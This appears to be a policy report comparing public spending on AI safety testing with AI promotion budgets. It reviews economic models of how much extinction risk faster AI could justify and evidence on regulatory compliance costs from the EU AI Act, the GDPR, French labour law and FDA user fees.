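Governments spend much more on promoting AI than on testing it. In July 2026 the White House pledged $5 billion for AI in science, to pay for research awards, datasets and facilities (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). In Britain, *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2026) announced £1.6 billion for AI over the four years to 2030 from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public research funder.

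The table converts pounds at $1.33 and Canadian dollars at $0.72.

| Body or programme | Amount as stated | US dollars per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | $10 million | Model testing, standards, support for adoption of American AI |
| CAISI, as IFP recommends | $84 million a year | $84 million | All tasks in the AI Action Plan |
| AISI | £66 million a year | $88 million | Model testing and safety research |
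| EU AI Office | More than 140 planned staff | About $49 million at American staff costs | Enforcement, safety and promotion of AI |
| Canada's AI safety institute | C$50 million over five years | $7 million | Safety research |
| US pledge for AI in science | $5 billion, no period stated | $5 billion if spent in one year, $1 billion if over five | Research awards, datasets and facilities |
| UKRI funding for AI | £1.6 billion over four years | $530 million | Research, training, computing and business innovation |
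| 1% of British GDP | About £30 billion | $40 billion | For comparison |
| 1% of American GDP | $310 billion | $310 billion | For comparison |

UKRI's AI funding is about six times AISI's budget. The American pledge is 500 times CAISI's budget if the government spends it in one year and 100 times if it takes five. The pledge may not all be new money. Total federal research funding is due to fall, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that the pledged money would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies.

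These ratios don't prove that governments spend too little on safety. Laboratories and supercomputers cost more than a team of testers, and a government can reasonably want both new medicines and safe models. Much of the science money will also go to work that has little to do with the frontier models causing most concern. A better comparison is what an extra $10 million would achieve in each place. That sum would add 0.2% to the science pledge but double CAISI's appropriation, and the administration has already given CAISI more tasks than it can carry out.

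Jones's benchmark of 1% of GDP is about 31,000 times CAISI's budget and 450 times AISI's. No testing centre could usefully spend that much, but both bodies could grow many times larger before their budgets became hard to justify on cost-benefit grounds.

### Why safety spending is hard to count

Even the $10 million for CAISI doesn't all go to safety. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre. Two were supporting AI adoption throughout the American economy and encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, and a third was tracking competition with China. The same test can serve several purposes, because a company that wants to sell a model to a bank and an official who worries about cyberattacks both need to know how secure the model is.

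Other spending reduces AI risk without appearing in any AI budget. The House Appropriations Committee proposed up to $6 million in 2027 for NIST to develop standards for screening orders of synthetic DNA. Such screening could stop someone from making a dangerous virus with an AI model's help, but it would be just as useful against someone who had learned the method from a textbook, so it would be odd to count either none or all of the money as AI safety spending.

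Export controls receive much more money. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which restricts sales of advanced chips to China and other countries, received $235 million in 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. That figure rises to $414.2 million in the committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The increase alone is about 18 times CAISI's annual appropriation. Supporters of export controls may argue that a larger American lead leaves more time for safety work. But the bureau also handles many goods unrelated to AI, and its main purpose is to protect American technology from rivals.

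Research budgets raise the opposite problem, because they can include safety work under a general heading. One of UKRI's six priorities for its £1.6 billion is "responsible and trustworthy AI", which could include studies of how to make models reliable. UKRI will also run some projects for the government department that houses AISI, so adding the two budgets together may count some money twice.

The definition of safety spending hardly affects the comparison with GDP. NIST's entire AI programme and the whole export-control bureau together cost about $290 million in 2026, less than 0.001% of American GDP. Safety projects in the defence and intelligence agencies would add to this, but they would have to be enormous to bring the total near 1%. The definition matters more when comparing countries. Britain spends almost nine times as much as the United States if the American total includes only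 CAISI, but less than twice as much if it includes all of NIST's AI work.

### What limits the work besides money

A testing body has to compete with AI companies for staff. NIST's planned new posts pay up to $169,279 a year, while IFP assumes an average of about $195,000 for technical staff and says senior researchers would need more. The House bill caps the number of "critical technical experts" that CAISI could hire, and Obernolte withdrew an amendment to remove the cap. If Congress raised the budget without changing the pay or the cap, CAISI might struggle to fill the posts or have to rely on contractors.

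CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. The Commerce Department hired one in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Since then, the head of NIST has also served as CAISI's acting director.

Testers also need access to the models, preferably before release. AISI gets it by working closely with the companies. Access in the United States has been less consistent. According to IFP, the agency that defends American power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure still could not use Claude Mythos weeks after Anthropic released it.

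Agreements of this kind are voluntary, so a company could refuse to take part or hand over a model too late for thorough testing, and a bigger budget would not change that. The EU AI Office has more power because the AI Act lets it demand information and fine developers. In Congress, Obernolte and Lori Trahan have drafted a bill that would give CAISI a legal basis and set rules on frontier-model safety. If testing became compulsory, an understaffed centre could delay releases, which would cost much more than the money saved on its budget.

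Funding also cannot make a testing body independent. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had described a plan, first reported by the news site The Information, to move three senior CAISI officials there, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Critics fear that the White House could alter or soften the centre's findings to please AI companies. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. These accounts all rely on unnamed officials, so the details remain uncertain.

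A testing body can be close to political leaders and still be credible. AISI sits inside a government department, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, but it publishes its research, so outside experts can check its methods. CAISI has stopped publishing its safety evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Unless CAISI starts publishing them again, the public will not see the results, even if Congress pays for twice as many tests.

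## What slower AI development would cost

Researchers calculate what people would gain from having AI sooner from assumptions about how fast AI would raise incomes and how much it would lengthen lives. They then ask how large a risk of extinction those gains could justify. The answers range from less than 0.001% to 97%, mostly because of different assumptions about the value of a year of life and the number of years AI would add.

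### Growth against survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked when people should keep using an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. *American Economic Review: Insights* later published it as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024).

In the simpler of his two models, people choose how many years, T, to run the AI. Each year raises consumption at a rate g and brings a chance δ that everybody dies. To keep the mathematics short, Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and survivors enjoy the higher consumption from then on. People pick the T that makes expected satisfaction as large as possible:

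e^(−δT) · u(c₀ · e^(gT))

Here e^(−δT) is the chance of survival, c₀ is consumption today and u is the satisfaction that consumption brings. One more year of AI adds g to consumption and costs δ times the value of a year of life. If v(c) is that value, measured in years of consumption, people should stop when

v(c) = g/δ

In the United States v is about 6, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. Jones assumes that AI would bring growth of 10% a year, five times the American average over the past 150 years. If the risk is 1% a year, g/δ (growth divided by risk) is 10, so the AI is worth running for a while. At 2% it is 5, which is below v, so people should never switch the AI on. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up", so the example mainly shows how sharply the answer can change within a range of risk that nobody can narrow.

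How long the AI should run also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists write as γ. When γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption always adds the same amount of satisfaction. When γ is 2, satisfaction has an upper limit, and each doubling closes half of the remaining gap. In that case, with v at 6, the average American already has six-sevenths of the satisfaction that infinite consumption would bring. Further growth then adds little compared with what death would take away, so v rises quickly and people reach the stopping point sooner.

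| γ | Years of AI use, at 1% risk a year | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

The same reasoning implies that people with different incomes will disagree about AI. Poor people gain much more from an extra dollar than rich people do, so they could reasonably accept more risk from AI.

### Longer lives change the answer

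Jones's richer model has a one-time risk of extinction when people adopt the AI. He calculates the highest risk at which adopting it is still better than never doing so. He also considers that AI might bring a "singularity", which in this model means immediate infinite consumption, and that it might cut the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
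|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, going from 10% growth to infinite wealth raises the acceptable risk by only about two percentage points, while halving the death rate raises it by 24 points. Someone who already has most of the satisfaction that money can buy gains little from more money, but an extra year of life is worth as much as the years before it. Jones writes that longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units".

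A rough calculation reproduces most of this effect. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year and adds the 1% annual death rate, for a total of 2%. Halving the death rate lowers the total to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more. That gain justifies up to a 25% chance of losing everything.

In Jones's model, people who care more about the distant future accept less risk if AI only makes people richer, but can accept more if it also lowers the death rate. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%. The 91.2% figure deserves little weight because Jones chose a discount rate at which the value of future years shrinks by 0.05% a year with AI and 0.55% without it, which makes the future with AI worth about eleven times as much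 almost by construction. In his simpler example with no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%.

In the model, a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree, and their view would lower all of these limits.

Jones also calculates his limits by comparing adopting AI now with never adopting it, whereas most proposals to slow AI would only postpone it. He says waiting may be best while the risk can still fall, but he doesn't model this. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, added pauses to Jones's model. The original table in Houlden's post came from code with an error, and the corrected code shows pausing is best in some cases.

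### Why another model rejects almost any risk

Growiec and Prettner use similar mathematics but reach a much stricter conclusion. They study transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people, and assume that the fastest growth requires letting it take over the important decisions. Humanity could then die out because the AI's goals conflict with human welfare from the start, or because they are good at first and go wrong later, when nobody can correct them any more.

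Their main case has a γ of 1.5, a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30% a year after the takeover, compared with 1.75% without it. A planner acting for humanity would then develop transformative AI only under these conditions:

- If extinction would come at once or not at all, its probability must be below 0.28%.
- If extinction is certain to come eventually, it must be at least 196 years away.
- If there is a 0.003% chance of immediate extinction, the chance that the AI later proves impossible to correct and kills everyone after 50 years must be below 1.2%.
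- If the danger keeps growing as people get richer, the planner would never develop it.

With γ at 1, the highest risk of immediate extinction that the planner would accept rises from 0.28% to 45%. Growiec and Prettner consider values above 1 more realistic, and conclude that the planner would avoid transformative AI in nearly all scenarios unless it is almost completely safe. They worry that the actual decision will be made by a few company heads and politicians who are unusually willing to take risks.

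Jones also thinks γ is probably above 1, so that cannot explain the disagreement. With γ at 2 and growth of 10%, he accepts a risk of 4.9%, while Growiec and Prettner accept less than 0.001%. They differ mainly in how much they think a year of life is worth. Jones takes his value from the figures governments use. Growiec and Prettner assume that life has no value at the minimum consumption needed to survive and becomes more valuable as consumption rises. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which would mean someone could survive on roughly a dollar a year.

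This assumption makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption in their main case, compared with Jones's value of 6. At Jones's figure for average consumption, that is about $17 million instead of $250,000. If we use Jones's value and keep everything else in their main case the same, the acceptable risk rises from 0.28% to about 16%.

Growiec and Prettner also leave longer lives out of their main calculations. They agree that a lower death rate would strengthen the case for accepting the risk from AI, but they treat it as a reduction in other extinction risks, such as nuclear war, and argue that these are tiny compared with the risk from AI. That doesn't answer Jones, who considers AI that prevents common causes of death such as cancer and heart disease. Suppose that one percentage point of their 3% discount rate represents ordinary mortality and AI halves that mortality. The acceptable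 risk then rises from 0.28% to about 17%, even with their own value of life. Changing the value of life as well raises it to about 30%, close to Jones's result.

The 0.28% limit therefore requires realistic risk aversion, a value of life far above any that governments use, and an AI that does nothing for health. Their more general point still holds, because on Jones's figures too, higher incomes alone justify only a small risk of extinction once γ is 2 or more. Any case for taking a large risk then has to rest on AI's medical benefits.

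### Counting the people who die while others wait

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most ambitious version of the medical case. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might prevent most of those deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), he compares developing it to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to playing Russian roulette. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease eventually will.

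Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are alive now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, and x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

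This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure has attracted much of the attention, but it says little about timing, because it leaves out the option of launching later, when the AI is safer. Bostrom's next model includes that option. Each year of waiting, some people die who could have lived for centuries, while safety research removes a fixed percentage of the remaining AI risk. If P is the current risk, another year is worth waiting for as long as it lowers P by more than about

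2.5% × (1 − P) − 0.07%

Someone with 40 years left to live has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which would fall to 0.07% after a successful AI launch. If the risk from launching, P, is 20%, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it lowers P by at least about 1.9 percentage points. Research that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year would lower P by 2 points in the first year and by less each year after that, so the best wait is short.

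| Share of the risk that research removes each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 1%, future discounted by 3% a year | Launch at once | Launch at once | 29 years |
| 10%, future discounted by 3% a year | Launch at once | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |

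In these cases, very slow safety progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress does too because a short wait is enough. Discounting lengthens the waits because most of the benefit from a 1,400-year life lies far in the future.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after researchers have built a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study the system itself. He therefore recommends moving quickly until that point and pausing before wide use. In one of his scenarios, where the system is five years away, the best pause is about four months if the initial risk is 5%, nine months if it is 20%, and 1.3 years if it is 50%. If people could also choose the speed of development, they would often do best to build the system sooner and then pause. He adds that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

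His formula overstates the harm of short delays. It assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which gives people 40 years to live on average, but the actual rate is about 0.76% a year, or 170,000 deaths a day. Most people alive today would die decades from now, so a delay of a year or two wouldn't deprive them of the longer life. With the actual death rate, a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year would justify waiting several years instead of eight months.

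Critics have objected more to what the calculation leaves out. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, regards *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A commenter on the paper's forum version accepted the arithmetic but said that the paper assumed away almost all the moral and practical problems, and expected people to quote it in support of going faster. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse this way of counting as the whole truth, and that he wanted to work out what follows from one part of a reasonable moral view.

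That is a fair defence of the exercise, but it limits what a government could conclude from it, because a count of remaining years leaves out what people want for their descendants. If future generations count fully, the deaths caused by waiting matter less compared with extinction, and Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. People who share the narrower view would also disagree about timing, since someone old or seriously ill has good reason to want an earlier launch than someone young and healthy would.

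### What a one-year delay must achieve

Jones's richer model can put a price on a delay of one year. Take γ = 2, with the future discounted by 1% a year before ordinary deaths. If m is the death rate and g is growth, the total value of the future, starting from today's consumption, is

7/(1% + m) − 1/(1% + m + g)

A year of life at today's standard is worth 6 units. If an AI carries no risk, raises growth from 2% to 10% and leaves the death rate at 1%, the future is worth 341.7 units if the AI launches immediately and 341.0 if it launches a year later. The loss from waiting is equivalent to about 40 days of life per person. If the AI also halves the death rate, the values are 458.0 and 455.0, and the loss is equivalent to about six months of life per person.

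The table shows how much the year must lower the risk of extinction to make up for this loss.

| Risk if people launch now | Cut needed, counting consumption only | Cut needed if AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.18 percentage points | 0.64 points |
| 5% | 0.10 points | 0.56 points |
| 10% | None | 0.46 points |

The required cut gets smaller as the risk rises, because waiting also gives everyone one more year before they face the danger. At a 10% risk, that year is worth slightly more than the lost consumption.

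If AI would save lives, a delay must reduce extinction risk by much more to be worthwhile. Halving the death rate would save 0.5% of the population in a year, and a 0.5-point higher chance of extinction would kill the same number on average. Bostrom's assumption that people would live much longer doesn't raise the required reduction by much. With the world's actual death rate and a 1% extinction risk, his assumptions require a reduction of about 0.7 points, because the only people who would miss out on longer lives are those who die during the year's delay.

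Whether a delay can cut the risk that much depends on how fast safety research progresses. Counting only consumption, if a year of research removes a tenth of the risk, the delay is worthwhile when the risk is above about 1.6%. If AI also halves the death rate, the threshold rises to about 5.5%. The 2023 survey's median of 5%, which covered more than extinction, falls between these thresholds.

These figures probably overstate the cost of most real delays, because they assume that the AI brings its full benefits at launch and that the delay holds back all of them, even those that existing models could provide. But the calculation also assumes that nobody else launches the same AI during the year, and that the extra time makes AI safer.

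### When faster growth lowers the total risk

Slowing down could also increase the total risk, as Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in a 2020 paper that *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) summarises. Faster growth may make each year more dangerous, but it also makes people rich enough to spend heavily on safety sooner, so there may be fewer dangerous years.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) develops this idea. It supposes that the hazard rate, the chance of a catastrophe in a given period if none has happened yet, depends only on how advanced technology is. The total danger is then the hazard rate at each level of technology multiplied by the time spent there, added up across all levels. For example, if a dangerous stage has a hazard rate of 0.2% a year and lasts 50 years, the chance of a catastrophe is about 9.5%. If people get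 through it in 25 years, the chance is about 4.9%.

Stopping at a stage of technology that carries a yearly risk of catastrophe would be the worst choice, because even a small yearly risk makes a catastrophe almost certain if it continues forever. Going back to an earlier stage wouldn't help for long. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that a world returned to 1924 would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

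The argument works only if technology eventually makes the world safe. If it never does, a catastrophe is certain however fast technology develops. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think wealth could make the world safe, even if new technology is always more dangerous in itself. In their model, a government can give up some consumption to lower the hazard rate. Richer societies give up more because each dollar matters less to them and they have a more valuable future to protect. The hazard rate can therefore rise and then fall as incomes grow, as pollution does in some countries. Expecting faster growth can also make people more careful today, because they have more to lose.

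The argument for speed could fail if safety measures don't speed up along with technology. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the hazard rate is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and safety measures improve with time t alone. If A grows like the square root of 1 + t, humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving for ever. If it grows like (1 + t)^1.5, the chance is zero. Their result in favour of speed also assumes that all technologies advance together, so it doesn't apply to a policy that speeds up AI while defences against its misuse keep developing at the same pace as before.

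It also matters whether the danger comes from having a technology or from developing it. A model that can help terrorists make a virus is dangerous for as long as people can use it without good defences, so getting to those defences sooner helps. Switching on an AI that might immediately escape control is a single gamble. In their 2025 slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe this second kind of danger with the hazard rate

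δ = (speed of progress)^ζ × f

where f depends on the level of technology and the safety policy. When ζ is 1, going twice as fast doubles the danger per year and halves the number of years, so speed has no direct effect on the total. When ζ is above 1, running many risky experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after another, and going faster can raise the total risk. A careful government may offset some of that increase.

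The newest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, December 2025) argues that the speed of progress that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may be high. According to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), this speed can be finite when faster experimentation raises the danger more than proportionally, so faster is not always safer. Faster progress brings both more consumption and less risk up to that speed, after which people have to choose between them.

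Nobody has measured where that speed lies for AI, but the greatest concern in this debate is losing control of a new system, a danger that comes from development. Whether slowing down reduces that danger depends mostly on what safety researchers need. A slower pace lets them catch up if they mainly need time. But if they mainly need more capable models to study, part of their progress will slow too, and the delay will improve safety less than its supporters expect.

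## What studies of regulation show about compliance costs and innovation

The models so far assume a level of prevention spending or a length of delay. To measure what a particular rule costs, researchers need evidence from companies about what they pay to comply and which products they abandon or delay. Little of this evidence comes from AI. Researchers have forecast the cost of the EU's AI Act and have measured the effects of rules on phone apps, French employers and American medicines.

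### How one cost estimate produced very different totals

The AI Act puts many of its duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps to choose job applicants or run a power grid. Before proposing the Act in 2021, the European Commission hired CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies to estimate what compliance would cost. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, assumed that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop. They listed the tasks each requirement would create and used standard German government tables to estimate how long each task takes. To the cost of that labour they added outside data and services and extra staff. The five requirements came to €29,277 per system:

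- €2,763 for checking the training data
- €4,390 for documents and records
- €3,627 for giving information to users
- €7,764 for human oversight
- €10,733 for making the system robust and accurate

This is 17% of the development cost, but only for a company that previously did none of these things. Renda and colleagues expected the figure to fall to €18,629, or 11%, by 2025, after deducting the cost of what companies would do anyway and the savings they would make as they gained practice.

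The Center for Data Innovation (CDI), a think tank critical of the Act, published a much higher total. *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller's press release for the CDI report, also put the annual cost at €10.9 billion by 2025. The €31 billion is 17% of all the AI investment in the EU that Renda and colleagues forecast for 2021 to 2025, about €182 billion. The Commission used the same unit costs and estimated no more than €500 million a year.

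The table shows how the totals for 2025 differ. The first three rows use the higher of two forecasts of AI investment. Using the lower forecast would roughly halve their totals.

| What the calculation includes | Cost per system | Share of AI systems covered | EU total for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five requirements, for companies starting from nothing | €29,277 | 100% | €11.4 billion |
| The same, minus what companies already do | €18,629 | 100% | €7.3 billion |
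| The same, for high-risk systems only | €18,629 | 10% | €726 million |
| The Commission's version, without accuracy and human oversight | €6,000–7,000 | 5–15% | €100–500 million |

The share of AI systems covered makes the biggest difference to the cost. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller said that the debate "rests on what fraction of AI systems will be deemed high risk". CDI's report classed sectors making up about 35% of the economy as high-risk. CEPS's reply, *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021), pointed out that the Act covers particular uses, not whole sectors. In education, for example, it covers systems that assess students or decide who gets a place, but not every program a school buys. Even if 35% of all AI systems were high-risk, the total after deducting the cost of existing practice would be about €2.5 billion a year, less than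 a quarter of Mueller's figure.

The European Commission's lower estimate of the cost per system is easier to dispute. In its impact assessment, the Commission left out the cost of ensuring accuracy because a competent company already makes sure that its product works. It also left out human oversight, which costs about €5,000 to €8,000 a year, because the user pays for it. This is a reasonable way to estimate what developers pay, but it understates the cost to the whole economy because a hospital or employer still has to pay for oversight every year.

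Certification adds to compliance costs. Renda and colleagues assumed that an outside body would examine every high-risk system, which brought their 2025 total to about €1.5 billion. The Commission let most developers check their own systems and expected certification to cost about €100 million.

CDI and CEPS also disagreed about small firms. Mueller warned that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS suspected that he had added a year's upkeep of €71,400 to €330,000, the highest estimate for setting up a quality management system (written procedures and audits for controlling how a company makes its products). But Renda and colleagues themselves give almost exactly this sum for a company with 100 employees and no existing system. For a company with 50 employees, the largest that CDI counted as small according to Tech Monitor, their range is €216,000 to €319,000.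 Mueller's figure was therefore too high, but a small firm without a system could still face a very large bill. The Commission excluded this expense because it believed that most companies making AI already have such systems.

CEPS was right to dispute the €31 billion estimate, which treats every AI system as high-risk and assumes that no company has any compliance measures in place. CEPS's own forecast is also uncertain. Most of the experts at a workshop thought the assumed wage of €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists, and the estimates exclude fees for outside lawyers and consultants.

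None of these totals includes the cost of delay. Renda and colleagues acknowledge that they did not estimate the cost of entering the market late, which they call a major opportunity cost. ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) explains that CDI's total also leaves out lost investment and entrepreneurs who move abroad. A compliance total can fall when a rule does more damage, because a company that abandons a product no longer pays to make it comply. Some small firms told Renda and colleagues that they might avoid high-risk products because of compliance costs.

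### What companies pay now

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) and *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) both still cite the 2021 forecasts of 17% and €400,000 as estimates of what the EU AI Act could cost, although neither figure comes from a company's accounts.

Nobody can yet measure the full cost of the high-risk rules, because EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone them. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) reports that when the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, its staff conceded that some of the 2021 estimates could be too low. The Commission expected its amendments to save companies up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half of that, about €223 million, would come from removing a duty on companies to make sure their staff understand AI. That duty was not among the five requirements in the 2021 estimate. Delaying the high-risk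 rules would save between €68 million and €204 million.

These savings are close to the Commission's original upper estimate for the whole Act. The new duty explains part of this, but the comparison also suggests that the first estimate was too low or the savings are overstated. The Commission did no separate impact assessment of the amendments, so it did not weigh the savings against the harm that the dropped or delayed rules might have prevented. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, calls the changes a rollback of safeguards.

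The Commission's impact assessment cites a survey on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data in the EU since 2018. In the survey, 40% of small and medium-sized firms had spent more than €10,000 on compliance in the first year, and 16% had spent more than €50,000. These figures are per company, while the AI Act estimates are per system, but they suggest that costs vary widely between firms, so an average can hide serious difficulties for some.

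The 2021 estimates are almost irrelevant to frontier AI. The Commission's original proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers added them during negotiations after the release of ChatGPT (Meyers 2025, *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*). The 17% figure is also for a system that costs €170,000. If a company spent $1 billion on a model, 50 compliance staff would cost it about $17.5 million a year, or less than 2% of the cost of the model, at the $350,000 per person that IFP assumes for government testers. Paperwork is a minor expense for such a company, and a month's delay to the release could matter much more.

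The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but no study has measured how much frontier companies spend on compliance or how long the rules delay a model. Meyers reports that technology companies appear to have slowed or paused some AI features in Europe at least partly because of the Act. Europeans lose out when this happens, but the companies can keep developing these features and sell them elsewhere. The reports therefore show that some products reached Europe late, but provide little evidence about whether the Act has slowed AI development itself.

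### What the GDPR did to phone apps

A total of compliance costs leaves out how companies and customers respond to a rule. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* lists several effects that such a total misses, including higher prices, extra harm to small firms and changes in how much people trust AI. To detect these effects, researchers have to compare what happened under a rule with what would probably have happened without it.

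In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. The apps that left were mostly little used, so their loss did limited harm. The drop in new apps was a bigger problem because nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, so halving the number of new apps means losing some successes as well as failures.

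To estimate the GDPR's long-run effect on app users, Janssen and colleagues built a model of how people choose apps and when developers find it profitable to make one. They calculated that the regulation would reduce app use and the benefit people get from apps by about a third.

The fall in new apps is large and sudden, which makes the GDPR a plausible cause. But the law affected developers worldwide who had European users, so no unaffected group of similar apps could serve as a control. The loss of a third also depends on the model and leaves out the value of better privacy. Someone who cares a lot about privacy could accept all the numbers and still think the law was worth having.

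An app can be the work of one person, who may give up if a new rule takes a month to understand. A company that trains frontier models has lawyers and billions of dollars at stake, so it is unlikely to leave the market for that reason. The result applies better to the many small companies that build products on top of frontier models. If a rule meant for the largest developers also covered these companies, people could lose a lot of useful products, and the gain in safety might be small.

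### Rules that change which innovations companies pursue

Under French labour law, a company that reaches 50 employees takes on many extra duties, such as setting up committees to represent its workers. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen found that companies just below this limit were noticeably less likely to innovate. They also found that when demand for companies' products rose for reasons outside their control, most companies responded with more patents, but those just under 50 employees responded much less. A successful invention would have made them grow past the limit, so they had less reason to pursue one.

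Aghion and colleagues then fitted a model of the whole economy to these results. They found that the rules worked like a tax of about 2.5% on profits and reduced total innovation by just over 5%. Almost all the loss was in minor improvements. Companies near the limit were still willing to pursue radical inventions, probably because a large enough success would easily cover the cost of the extra duties.

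The evidence that companies hold back near the limit is strong, because a company with 48 employees is otherwise much like one with 52. The 5% estimate is less certain because it depends on the model. It also concerns labour law, not product safety, and frontier AI companies are far above any such limit. The study is more useful as a warning about thresholds. If testing duties begin at a set amount of training compute, a company near that amount may train a slightly smaller model to avoid them. Leading companies are less likely to do this because they compete to have the most capable model.

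Some rules push innovation in a useful direction. Since 2005, the EU has made power stations and large factories hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) compared companies in this scheme with similar companies that were outside it because their plants were too small. The scheme increased regulated companies' low-carbon patents by as much as 10% without reducing their other patents.

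The carbon scheme rewards a company for every tonne of carbon dioxide it avoids emitting, however it does so. Requiring the same documents for every AI model offers no such reward. A testing rule comes closer, because a company that finds a better way to make its models safe will pass sooner. But the danger from an AI model is harder to measure than carbon dioxide emissions, so a company might put its effort into passing the test without making the model much safer.

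The Commission expected the AI Act to redirect investment too, since companies might prefer products outside the high-risk category. It also argued that people would trust regulated AI more and buy more of it, which could offset the added cost. That is possible, but the impact assessment does not measure it. Meyers wants the Act to be more predictable, but thinks other factors have held back European growth much more than regulation has.

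### How fees made drug reviews faster

Regulators also cause delay when they have too few staff, and this kind of delay is cheaper to fix. In the early 1990s, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often took more than two years to decide on a new medicine, partly because applications had to wait for a reviewer. Under a 1992 law, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, drug companies paid fees that the FDA used to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency agreed to targets for finishing most reviews on time. If the agency missed a target, the drug was not automatically approved.

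The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities*, a 2002 report by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated the value of having drugs on the market earlier. Drug companies gained $7 billion to $11 billion from sales and patients gained $7 billion to $20 billion in health benefits, for a total of $14 billion to $31 billion. They converted this total into 140,000 to 310,000 years of life at $100,000 per year, rather than counting the years directly.

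They also estimated an extreme upper limit on the harm from faster approval by attributing to the law all the harm from drugs that companies submitted under it and later withdrew for safety reasons. That came to about 56,000 years of life, well below even the low estimate of the benefit. This method misses harm from drugs that stayed on the market, but it also counts harm from withdrawn drugs that a slower review would have approved anyway.

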